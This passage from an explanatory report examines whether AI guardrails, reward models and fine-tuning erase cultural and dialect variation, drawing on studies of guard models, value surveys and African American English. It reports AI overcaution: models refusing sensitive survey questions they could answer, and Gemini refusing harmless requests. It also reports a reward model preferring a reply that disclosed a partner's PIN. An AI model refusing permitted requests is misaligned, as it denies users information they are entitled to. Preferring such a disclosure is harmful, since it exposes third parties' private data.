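| CultureGuard 8B | Fixed categories, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Reads the policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Reads the policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Reads the policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
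| DeepSeek 3.1 | General-purpose model | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Most of the policy-reading guards and general-purpose models applied the rules almost perfectly in English but much less well in African languages. A guard that misses violations in Yoruba protects Yoruba speakers less, even if its policy is sensitive to their culture. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did far worse than the smaller one when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language.

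Translation may explain part of the drop. Eleven of the 15 models scored higher when the policy stayed in English, and the policies were often poorly translated. On an automatic quality score out of 100, policies averaged 43 in Igbo and 54 in Yoruba, while conversations in both languages averaged 92. The researchers discarded pairs in which either the policy or the conversation scored 70 or below, but they set that threshold with the help of only four native speakers, who checked 20 pairs each.

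The test can't show how much local norms contribute, because Abdullahi and colleagues did not compare a guard's results under local and generic policies on the same conversations. The policy-reading guards beat Llama Guard, but the policies also determined the right answers, which put Llama Guard at a disadvantage because it has its own fixed categories. The researchers also did not measure variety in speech. A local policy might stop a guard from blocking legitimate local expressions, but the guard can't make a chatbot use them.

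### What the developers' documents ask for

Developers' policies could affect far more people than a persona prompt. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mentions homogenisation, though of opinions rather than speech. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks to a very large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. They want it to encourage independent thinking and avoid "a homogenization of views". They also acknowledge that what is appropriate on political and religious subjects can differ between regions and cultures, and hope that people from many ethical traditions would find Claude "culturally savvy".

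Some of the constitution's advice on helpfulness could protect a writer's voice. It says that a user who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, and that Claude should respect standards that users hold but may never state. For example, it says someone who asks for help with code probably doesn't want it in a different programming language. The same reasoning would count against turning a Nigerian writer's English into American English unless the writer asks for it.

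OpenAI's approach leaves more to the user. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, commits the company to customizability and to the freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Because the Model Spec lets users override defaults, it can accommodate cultural differences without settling which culture's norms are right. A Singaporean can tell the model to keep "lah", for example, but this does little for someone who doesn't notice that it has gone.

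### Firm rules or explained principles

Askell and Carlsmith argue that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but can produce bad results in situations the rules didn't anticipate. Judgement adapts better but is harder to check. The constitution therefore reserves absolute rules for extreme cases, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and none of these rules concerns culture. They also argue that a model trained to follow a narrow rule without the reason for it may draw a broader lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help to people who raise emotional topics might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

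For regional English, a firm rule might be to keep every expression on a list. A program can check that, but the rule wouldn't protect expressions missing from the list, and it would frustrate an Indian applicant who wants a cover letter in American English. A principle such as "preserve the writer's voice unless they ask for a change" covers both cases, but it is difficult to tell whether a model has followed it. Navneet and colleagues' results slightly favour the firm rule, since forced copying reduced erasure by 47% and the written instruction by 29%. However, the copying test used only 200 texts, and the instruction didn't explain why regional expressions matter, so the results don't show how well an explained principle would work.

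There is some evidence that a written constitution can change what a model says. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Huang and colleagues drew up a constitution with the help of about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on it scored lower on measures of bias than one trained on a constitution written by researchers. Because the constitutions differed, the comparison offers evidence about the effect of their content. OpenAI's announcement of the February 2025 Model Spec also mentions early results on how well models adhere to it, but a model that complies with a document might have behaved the same way without it. Neither kind of test measures whether a group's speech keeps its variety.

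Direct instructions can change the values a model expresses. Pourdavood cites a study by Tao and colleagues, who told GPT models to answer as a person from a particular country. This brought the models' answers closer to real survey responses for 71 to 81% of countries, but large gaps remained, especially for countries in the Global South.

Merely mentioning a country had much less effect in Pourdavood's own experiment. He turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice, such as one from a parent whose son had just come out as gay. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each request with no country given, and again after the user mentioned writing from one of 12 countries. Another run of the same model rated the position implied by each answer on the survey's scale. A human independently rated 40 of the answers, and those ratings closely matched the model's.

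For the 11 countries with survey data, the rating changed in only 25% of cases, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's real average. The advice for a user in Bangladesh therefore implied much the same values as the advice for one in Sweden. Some scales, such as the two-option questions about acceptable neighbours, were too coarse to register a small shift. Telling a model where you live also doesn't instruct it to adopt local values. Someone who wants to support a gay son may be glad that the advice doesn't change with the country.

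Pourdavood also reports that Claude's direct survey answers fell outside the range of national averages on 31 of 47 questions. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. Many people also answer 10, so an answer outside that range is not very remarkable. It is more relevant that Claude gave the same answer in all five attempts on 40 of the 47 questions, whereas people within any country disagree.

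Pourdavood suggests that the constitution is responsible, because earlier versions contained principles such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response, and a model that always picks the least or the most of something will end up at one end of the scale. This is plausible, but he had no version of Claude trained without a constitution for comparison, so the training text or human raters' preferences could equally be the cause. The experiment also can't show whether explained principles lead to less uniform answers, because Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, before Anthropic replaced its list of principles with explanations.

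## The case that guardrails make the flattening worse

A rule that tells a model to keep a writer's "kindly" may do too little but is unlikely to do harm. Most guardrails have other aims, such as preventing abuse or showing a fair mix of people, and critics argue that they flatten cultures as a side effect. A model may refuse to discuss the subjects on which cultures differ most, or may replace a forbidden stereotype with another one. An automated judge may wrongly rate writing in a dialect as rude or careless.

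### Refusals in the Middle East and North Africa

When a model declines a question about religion or women's rights, a user in Turkey gets the same reply as one in Morocco. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models decline such questions and whether they had an answer.

The researchers put 864 survey questions to 26 models. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a poll of Arab countries, along with 1.53 million human answers from 16 countries. The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their subjects, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. They classed 47 as benign, such as one on the importance of family, and the rest as moderate. The models with full post-training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and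 12.4% of the benign ones.

The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the average answer in the country concerned:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − country's average| / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

If a country averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the accuracy is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. When a model refused, the researchers calculated its average answer from the probabilities it gave to each point on the scale just as it began its reply. On sensitive questions, these withheld answers had an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely.

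Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly stops models from expressing cultural knowledge and does not destroy it. They found that altering a model's tendency to refuse changed whether it answered, which supports their view that the models still had the knowledge.

### What the withheld answers contained

The difference of 0.028 is a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The withheld answers were also not very accurate, since a score of 0.718 means they missed the country's average by about two and a half points.

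The comparison also seems to favour the withheld answers, because a weighted average can come out at 2.5, while a model that answers has to choose 2 or 3. When the researchers compared weighted averages on both sides, question by question, they still found a significant gap of 0.025, but that test had only 29 questions. On a wider set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive, the gap in average accuracy disappeared, although the spread of the withheld answers was still a little closer to the real spread.

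The count of refusals is more robust. People checked 500 responses that an automated judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Correcting for these mislabelled responses reduced the excess refusal rate on sensitive questions only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, averaged over all 26 models.

The most important point for homogenisation is that the withheld answers hardly reflected real differences of opinion between countries. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden probabilities favoured the majority answer in the country named in the prompt over majority answers from other countries. For most models, the advantage was zero or slightly positive. If the models had answered, users in different countries would probably still have received much the same reply.

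The answers the models did give were flattened as well, especially in Arabic. The models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of questions when prompted in English and 66.5% when prompted in Arabic, although real opinion differs considerably between, for example, the Gulf and the Maghreb. Refusal can't be the main cause of the flattening, because the scores that models assigned to different countries also moved closer together.

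### Suppressed knowledge or plain ignorance

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 sensitive questions into 11 that models often refused but answered fairly accurately when they did answer, nine that they answered readily but badly, and nine that they answered readily and well. Only the first group, fewer than half of this small set, fits the idea of suppressed knowledge.

| Subject | Questions | Refused | Accuracy when answered |
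|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

The researchers treat questions about LGBTQ+ people as the clearest case of suppression and questions about gender equality as the clearest case of ignorance or bias. But average accuracy was 0.58 for both, so only the refusal rate distinguishes them. The evidence for suppression looks stronger on domestic violence, where models refused more than a quarter of the time but were accurate when they answered.

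OLMo-32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, shows how refusal and accuracy changed along the way.

| Stage of training | Refused sensitive questions | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Imitating sample answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Learning from preferences | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

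Refusals nearly quadrupled after the second stage. (The 20.5% in the first row is probably mostly rambling, since a model with only pre-training hasn't learned to refuse.) But the same post-training brought the model's answers much closer to real opinion in the region, so a developer who skipped it would get fewer deliberate refusals and less accurate answers.

High refusal isn't inevitable either. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 percentage points less often than benign ones, and it had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones. ALLaM-7B, a model that specialises in Arabic, had the largest gap in the other direction, refusing sensitive questions 37.6 points more often. Zahraei and colleagues chose the region because its values often differ from the Western defaults that dominate safety training, but ALLaM-7B's result suggests that Western norms aren't the only source of caution. A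 developer in the region may have its own reasons for avoiding these subjects.

Persona prompts, which researchers often use to obtain cultural variation, slightly increased refusals. Across all 26 models, the refusal rate on sensitive questions was 24.1% when the prompt assigned a nationality and 21.8% when it assigned none. Asking how an average citizen would respond reduced the rate to 17.6% and produced more accurate averages. However, it also moved the models' full distributions of answers slightly further from the real ones, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who wants to see how much people within a country disagree.

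### Matching a survey and being right to say it

Libyan respondents, on average, rated the justifiability of homosexuality 1.1 out of 10. A model that told a gay teenager in Tripoli that homosexuality is never justifiable would get a nearly perfect score on this measure.

A high score therefore doesn't show that a model ought to give the answer. It matters whether the model is reporting an opinion or expressing it as its own. A guardrail that blocks "Most Libyans say that homosexuality is never justifiable" keeps information about a survey from the user, but a developer may have good reason to block the moral judgement "Homosexuality is never justifiable", even where most people agree with it. A model that always expressed the average local opinion would also flatten differences of opinion within the country.

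Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express the values they measured. They object that developers have already made this choice without consulting the people it affects. A policy grounded in local norms would partly answer this objection, but someone would still have to decide whose local norms to use.

### Judges that mark down a dialect

Companies produce and process too much text for people to check, so they use models to judge it. They may use a model's ratings to decide which texts to keep in the training data, which outputs to block, or which of two answers to train another model to favor. If the judging model rates text lower because of its dialect, all of these decisions could work against people who use that dialect.

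In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages in both standard English and African American English (AAE), keeping the content the same. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it was toxic. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers when a text was in AAE instead of standard English.

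| Judgement | Change for AAE, in percentage points | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Written by an educated person | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The largest result is for professional tone, but many AAE speakers themselves prefer standard English for formal tasks, so a model that calls AAE unprofessional may partly be describing a convention. It is more troubling that models rate the writer as less intelligent and the same message as more toxic, because that convention can't justify either rating.

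However, the study used few texts, and Törnberg added the AAE features from a list, which may have made the dialect denser than what people normally write. He also had no human ratings of the same texts, so the study shows that models treat the two versions differently, but not whether they are more prejudiced than human moderators.

### Reward models and AAE

A reward model has more influence over how another model writes, because its scores directly guide that model's training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and a good reward model gives the better one a higher score. The researchers converted the prompts and answers into AAE with programs that changed the grammar and respelled words to suggest pronunciation.

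All 17 reward models chose the better answer less often in African American English (AAE) than in standard English. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was significant for 12 of them. Some mistakes concerned safety. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model preferred a reply that gave the PIN as 1234. When someone asked in standard English where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a sympathetic answer, but it preferred a refusal when the answers were in AAE.

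The reward models also scored AAE answers 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the same answers in standard English. The gap remained when the prompt was in AAE, though it was usually a little smaller. Training on such scores would therefore encourage a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in standard English.

These effects are large, but they depend on machine-translated text. In earlier tests, AAE speakers rated the respelling program's text only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have lowered their scores for awkward writing as well as for dialect. The study also used 2,365 pairs of texts, each with AAE from a real speaker and a standard English version written by a person. Nine of the 17 reward models scored the AAE significantly higher, six scored the standard English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts were tweets with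 no prompt, though, and reward models are designed to score responses to prompts. Still, this was the only part of the study that used AAE written by real speakers, and it doesn't show a consistent bias.

Newer reward models also show a mixed pattern of bias. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that they scored isolated word fragments that occur only in AAE higher than those that occur only in standard English. When scoring whole passages of reasoning, however, some models penalised AAE on some tasks.

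### From a low score to a lost dialect

Suppose that AAE makes up 1% of the text a company has collected, and that a filter discards texts it classifies as toxic. If the filter discards 5% of the standard English and, using Törnberg's gap, 14% of the AAE, the share of AAE falls from 1% to 0.91%. One such filter would reduce the amount of AAE but wouldn't eliminate it. The remaining AAE might also be less representative, since the filter would be more likely to discard texts with the strongest dialect.

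Reward training can have a much larger effect. In its usual form, it pushes a model towards answers with high scores but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The best compromise multiplies the odds of choosing one answer over another by

exp(difference in score / β)

where β determines how heavily the training penalises change. Suppose that a model answers in AAE 30% of the time and that those answers score one point lower than equally good ones in standard English. With β at 1, the model would end up answering in AAE about 14% of the time, and with β at 0.5, only about 5%. Nobody has to write a rule against AAE for this to happen. A moderate penalty, applied in every comparison, is enough to make an uncommon way of writing rare.

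Researchers have tested the beginning and end of this process, but not the step between them. Mire and colleagues did not train any model on the scores they collected, and nobody has shown how much less AAE a model would lose if a fair judge replaced a biased one.

Finished models tend to prefer standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE) and had a separate model translate them into standard English. The researchers then gave six open models the start of a tweet and two ways to continue it, one in the original AAE and one in the translation. Across all the tweets, all six models tended to prefer standard English, even after an opening in AAE. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

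One would expect this if biased reward models had trained away the dialect, but there are other explanations. A language model wrote the standard English continuations, and such text may be easier for models to predict than a real tweet, whatever its dialect. Pre-training could also have caused the preference before any reward model was involved.

Yang's results make that last explanation more plausible. She gave nine models that had only been pre-trained the same reasoning problems in AAE and standard English, and calculated how each text would change the model's parameters if it were used for training. The changes from two versions of the same problem differed more than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. They should have been similar if the models treated dialect as mere wording. Guardrails may add to AAE's disadvantage, but they did not create all of it.

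The harm also depends on the task. Steering towards standard English is easier to defend in a chatbot's replies, where many AAE speakers prefer it, than in a tool that edits their own messages.

### When a correction becomes a stereotype

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players wouldn't get only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including requests set in a particular historical period. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

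The episode concerned images, but it shows how a rule that increases variety can erase differences between groups. Suppose that a model draws every crowd from the same mix of four ethnicities, whether the setting is modern London or a Viking village. Each image is varied, but viewers can't learn from it how the two populations differed. In the terms of the earlier two-group example, within-group variance is high and between-group variance is zero. Raghavan's remedy was for the model to show a range of people when the request leaves identity open and to follow the request when it doesn't. But a request for "a Viking" doesn't mention ethnicity, so the model has to infer from context that the rule shouldn't apply.

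Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in text. They asked GPT-3.5 to suggest jobs for people described by combinations of race, gender, sexuality and religion, and had human annotators label 11,964 answers. Some answers repeated a racial stereotype, such as "farm laborer" for a Latino man. Others had a diversity theme, such as organising campaigns for progressive candidates, which the model suggested for a Black Muslim person.

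| Race in the prompt | Diversity theme | Racial stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Latino | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| White | 21.2% | 5.8% |
| Asian | 15.3% | 18.2% |
| Not stated | 13.9% | 2.6% |

For white men, the model suggested jobs such as executive, software engineer, farmer and chef. For Black transgender women, it mostly suggested advocacy, social work and diversity consulting. None of these jobs is demeaning in itself, but together the suggestions confine people to careers based on their identity. GPT-3.5's stories about Black Americans who overcome prejudice had much the same fault.

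Kotek and colleagues blame guardrails that "appear to have been erected" to prevent offensive answers. They had no version of GPT-3.5 without those guardrails, so they inferred this from the answers they saw. Those answers may also reflect training text that contains many articles about minority advocates. Only one annotator labelled each answer, and deciding whether a job has a diversity theme takes some judgement.

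The researchers also disagreed about what the model should have said. Some wanted a noncommittal reply, such as that a Black woman can be anything she wants. Others wanted the model to ask about the person's interests, which would let the variation come from the individual. The noncommittal reply would give everyone the same answer.

Both cases involve older systems, from 2023 and early 2024. But Törnberg found what may be a current form of overcorrection. In a separate experiment, he changed only the first name in 211 short biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and the advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points. Yet 18 of the 19 also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. When the cue was AAE instead of a name, hireability fell by 30.5 points.

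His explanation is that developers correct the biases that are easiest for auditors to find. Anyone can change "Emily" to "Lakisha" in a job application and compare the scores, whereas dialect is harder to test. This is plausible, but he did not compare the models with their versions from before post-training. If he is right, a company could pass an audit based on names while its model continued to penalise people for how they write.

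### An order against "woke AI"

Critics of these corrections don't all want the same thing. In a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump objected to one model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and to another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. He blamed these outputs on "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which the order defines broadly enough to include the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

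The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be ideologically neutral and truthful, including about history. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, without handing over the model itself.

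The order criticises models for sacrificing accuracy to promote diversity. Kotek and colleagues would agree that a correction can distort a model's output, but they object that the model still reduced minorities to their identity. Mire and colleagues argue that a model which steers everyone towards standard English already favours white speakers.

The order doesn't mention dialect, and its neutrality requirement doesn't settle how a model should treat it. A company could regard standard American English as neutral because it is the most widely understood, or it could regard leaving each writer's dialect alone as neutral. Some officials might see an instruction to preserve regional English as an ideological judgement and others as plain accuracy, although disclosing the instruction would probably make it easier to defend. The order is itself a source of guardrails, and the people who write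 them will face the same kind of choice as the developers it criticises.

### Whether safety training can spare variation

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) offers a general theory of why guardrails have these side effects. Pre-training is the main cause of homogenisation, because models amplify whatever is most common in their data. Post-training adds a second kind, because when developers deliberately make the model's behaviour more uniform for safety, they also make other behaviour more uniform, often without knowing it.

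The theory draws on studies in which post-trained models produced less varied ideas and language than the same models before post-training. Rios-Sialer's own experiment found strong assumptions about gender in love stories about nurses written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it did not compare stages of training, so it can't show which stage was responsible. Post-training also teaches much besides safety. If raters like tidy, confident prose, a model can lose variety even if no safety rule contributes.

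Defenders of safety training reply that some convergence is its purpose, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English should also refuse in Yoruba. Dhingra gives an example that suggests how a model might be both safe and varied, but proposes no general way to resolve the conflict between safety and fair representation. In the example, answers about managing severe chronic pain should all avoid dangerous doses, but they can still cover a wide range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy. Dhingra also describes "safe completion", which leaves room for answers to differ, unlike a flat refusal, because the model leaves out the harmful details but still helps with what the person needs.

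How much wanted variation safety training removes should depend on how often the judge confuses it with harm. Suppose that training greatly reduces the variation in how harmful a model's texts seem to a judge, and that texts with more dialect also tend to seem more harmful. If the two traits follow bell curves with a straight-line relationship, and the training acts on dialect only through apparent harm, then

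share of dialect variation lost = *r*² × share of harm variation removed

where *r* is the correlation between dialect and apparent harm. If training removes 90% of the variation in apparent harm and *r* is 0.3, the model loses about 8% of its variation in dialect. If *r* is 0.7, it loses 44%. If the judge doesn't associate dialect with harm at all, it loses none.

On this reasoning, the developer can preserve more dialect without accepting more harm if it has a judge that can tell dialect from harm, perhaps one fine-tuned on cultural data. The iPhone example supports this. When the question was in AAE, the reward model scored the response that gave out the PIN higher, so its mistake was not excessive strictness about safety.

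## The case for changing the model or personalising it instead

A written rule is applied after a model's habits have formed. Many regional expressions still disappeared when a model was instructed to keep them, and a filter can only reject what a model has already written. Some researchers therefore want to change the model itself, by training it on what members of a group actually say or by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Others want an assistant that fits each user. *PersonaMail* (2026), a paper on personalised email writing, warns that a model may write a polite, generic email that leaves out the casualness, humour and cultural references the writer would naturally use. A rule for a whole group, such as speakers of Indian English, can't restore an individual's sense of humour.

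### Training on real people's answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on answers to 31 questions from the World Values Survey. The answers came from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Bolivia, China, Morocco, Nigeria and the United States. The models then answered the same questions in the role of 80 other respondents per country, using prompts that gave details such as each respondent's country, age, education and social class.

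The researchers used one measure of similarity for two purposes. For questions whose answers have an order,

similarity = 1 − |first answer − second answer| / (number of options − 1)

For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The two scores, each multiplied by 100, are

alignment = average similarity between a persona's answer and the real person's answer

diversity = average of (1 − similarity) between personas from different countries

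Suppose a question has four options, and a real Nigerian woman chose 2 but the model chooses 3 when playing her. The similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, which counts as 67 towards alignment. If the model then chooses 4 when playing a Chinese man, the two personas are one step apart, which counts as 33 towards diversity. If it chooses 3 for him as well, the pair counts as 0.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but greatly reduced diversity.

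| Measure | Before | After fine-tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 39 to 42% | 46 to 58% | 50% |
| Number of different options used | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

The models had mostly learned to give one popular answer for everyone. When asked how often they attend religious services, 39% of real respondents chose the most common of seven options, and the fine-tuned models heavily favoured it. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data did not restore diversity, so Western respondents were not the cause.

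The fine-tuned models didn't always settle on the most popular answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the models answered "not very much" every time. On the shares Zhang and colleagues report, always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 80 on their similarity measure, compared with about 74 for "not very much". This contradicts their suggestion that "not very much" is a safe compromise because it lies close to most people's answers.

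The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. After fine-tuning, usually fewer than 10% of the units that had been most active on these questions were still among the most active. They think training concentrated cultural information in a narrow part of the model, though they don't present this as proof of the cause.

Their warning about minorities within a country rests on mixed results. They report that fine-tuning made the models worse at representing the Nigerian subgroup that was already represented least well. With the full training data, alignment for this subgroup fell in three models, most sharply in Qwen2.5 (from 51.5 to 37.6), but rose in the other three. It fell in all six only when the training data left out the United States and Australia.

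### What the diversity score mixes together

Two people from different countries may disagree because their countries differ or because individuals differ within any country. If half the population of every country answered yes to a question and half answered no, the diversity score would be 50 even though the countries did not differ. The human score of 37.9 therefore includes a lot of ordinary disagreement among individuals.

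A model can score low even when identity explains too much of the variation in its answers. Suppose all personas give the same answer to half the questions, while on the other half every persona from 13 countries says yes and every persona from a fourteenth says no. In the second half, one seventh of the pairs from different countries disagree, so the overall score is about 7, similar to those of the fine-tuned models. Yet nationality explains all the variation, so the stereotyping index would be at its maximum. The score alone can't show whether a model has erased national differences or reduced each nation to a single opinion.

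The diversity score also depends on how answers are taken from the model. Zhang and colleagues always took the most likely one. If every country splits 60–40 on a question and a model learns this split perfectly, its most likely answer will always be the majority's. Its diversity score would still be 0, against 48 for real people.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, read the probabilities instead and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned four small models on the World Values Survey and two American surveys, then calculated the match probability for each question and demographic group. This is the chance that two answers are the same, or 1 minus the probability of differentiation that Lee and Lai used.

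For a group that splits 60–40, the match probability is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A model that always answers yes has a match probability of 1, which is 1.92 times the human figure. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers were too uniform, and the fourth had a typical ratio close to 1. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning also brought the simulated answers closer to the real distribution. Before it, 32 to 76% of a typical group's answers would have had to change to match that distribution, compared with 6 to 11% after training on all the data.

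Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model can't be badly wrong about variety once it predicts people's answers well enough:

error in match probability ≤ √(excess loss)

Excess loss is the average training penalty minus the lowest value any model could reach. If a group splits 60–40 and the model predicts 70–30, the excess loss is 0.023, so the error can be at most 0.15; the actual error is 0.06. This supports the earlier argument that the basic training penalty favours copying a group's disagreement.

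Small training sets can make matters worse. The model that began with about the right variety on one American survey became more than twice as uniform as people before it recovered. But lack of data probably doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' result, because they used over 20,000 examples, though these were only about 8,000 distinct answers in three wordings each. A likelier explanation is that the two teams read their models' answers differently, though neither tried the other's method on its own models. If that is right, fine-tuning can teach a model how a group disagrees, but a company that always takes the model's top answer will lose that variety.

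Both studies concern choices from a list, so neither shows that fine-tuning would protect words like "kindly" or "lah". Skobelev and colleagues also tested on respondents left out of training, but not on new questions, and a model may do worse on questions it hasn't trained on.

Training separate models is another way to keep a majority's answers from displacing everyone else's. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes one such system, Modular Pluralism, in which each module learns from a particular community's texts and gives its own answer. Someone has to decide which communities get a module, and each module could still hide differences within its community.

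### Steering a model towards a dialect

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses steering to counter the preference for standard English that its audit found in six open models.

All six models assigned higher probability to standard English continuations of tweets, even after an AAE opening. When the researchers asked the models directly which continuation was better, only four chose standard English more often. Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation 63% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was evenly split. The preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

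The models also labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. To separate the effect of dialect from translation errors, the researchers translated the standard English version back into AAE and kept only tweets that got the same label in the original and the back-translation. Depending on the model, 13 to 48% of those tweets got a different label in standard English.

"Correct" is imprecise here because the models were continuing or classifying tweets, not editing them. The audit shows a preference that could lead to unwanted corrections.

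To steer a model, the researchers first ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and standard openings through it. They subtracted the internal activity for the standard version from that for the AAE version and averaged the differences, which gave a "dialect direction" for each layer of the model. Next, they scrambled the AAE words in other tweets, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and noted where this did most to bring back a preference for AAE. They chose four layers. As the model writes, a program makes a small change in each:

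new activity = old activity + strength × weight of the layer × dialect direction

The percentages of AAE openings for which the six models chose the AAE continuation were as follows.

| Method | AAE continuation chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 30 to 44% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 36 to 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 42 to 54% |
| Steering | 50 to 66% |

Steering did better than the alternatives for every model, but models still often chose standard English. After standard openings, they chose the matching continuation almost as often as before, and their scores on general knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. Too much steering did harm, though, and at the highest strength Phi-4's rate of matching standard English fell from 89% to 68%.

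Gemma-3's rate before steering is hard to explain. The model chose AAE 63% of the time in the audit, but only 43% of the time in the steering test before steering and 61% after it. According to the paper, the two tests used different tweets, but random samples of this size should not differ by 20 points. Steering may only have returned Gemma-3 to roughly the rate it showed in the audit without steering.

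Three native speakers of AAE then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, forced, stereotyped or mocking, against 35% of the unsteered ones. This suggests that the unsteered models often produced clumsy AAE, as well as defaulting to standard English. The results are encouraging, but the judges belonged to the research team, and Southern AAE was not the variety that any of them knew best.

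The evidence that meaning is preserved is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports "91.3% semantic agreement" for its translations, but this is the share on which all three speakers gave the same verdict about whether the meaning was kept, including any they all agreed had lost it. For the steered text, the speakers judged only whether it followed naturally from the opening. Nobody has tested whether a steered model can edit a person's message without changing its meaning.

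Steering could also reduce variation within AAE. The program adds the same direction for every writer, and that direction is an average over thousands of tweets. A writer from Louisiana and one from Oakland might both end up closer to the average. The study compared continuations in pairs and did not measure how much the steered texts differed from one another.

### An assistant for each writer

Personalisation avoids a group average by learning from the individual. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use a mathematical model to work out when this would keep writers different. Unlike Castro and colleagues' model, in which writers choose how much to explain to the AI, it lets people's own style change as they use an assistant:

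next style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

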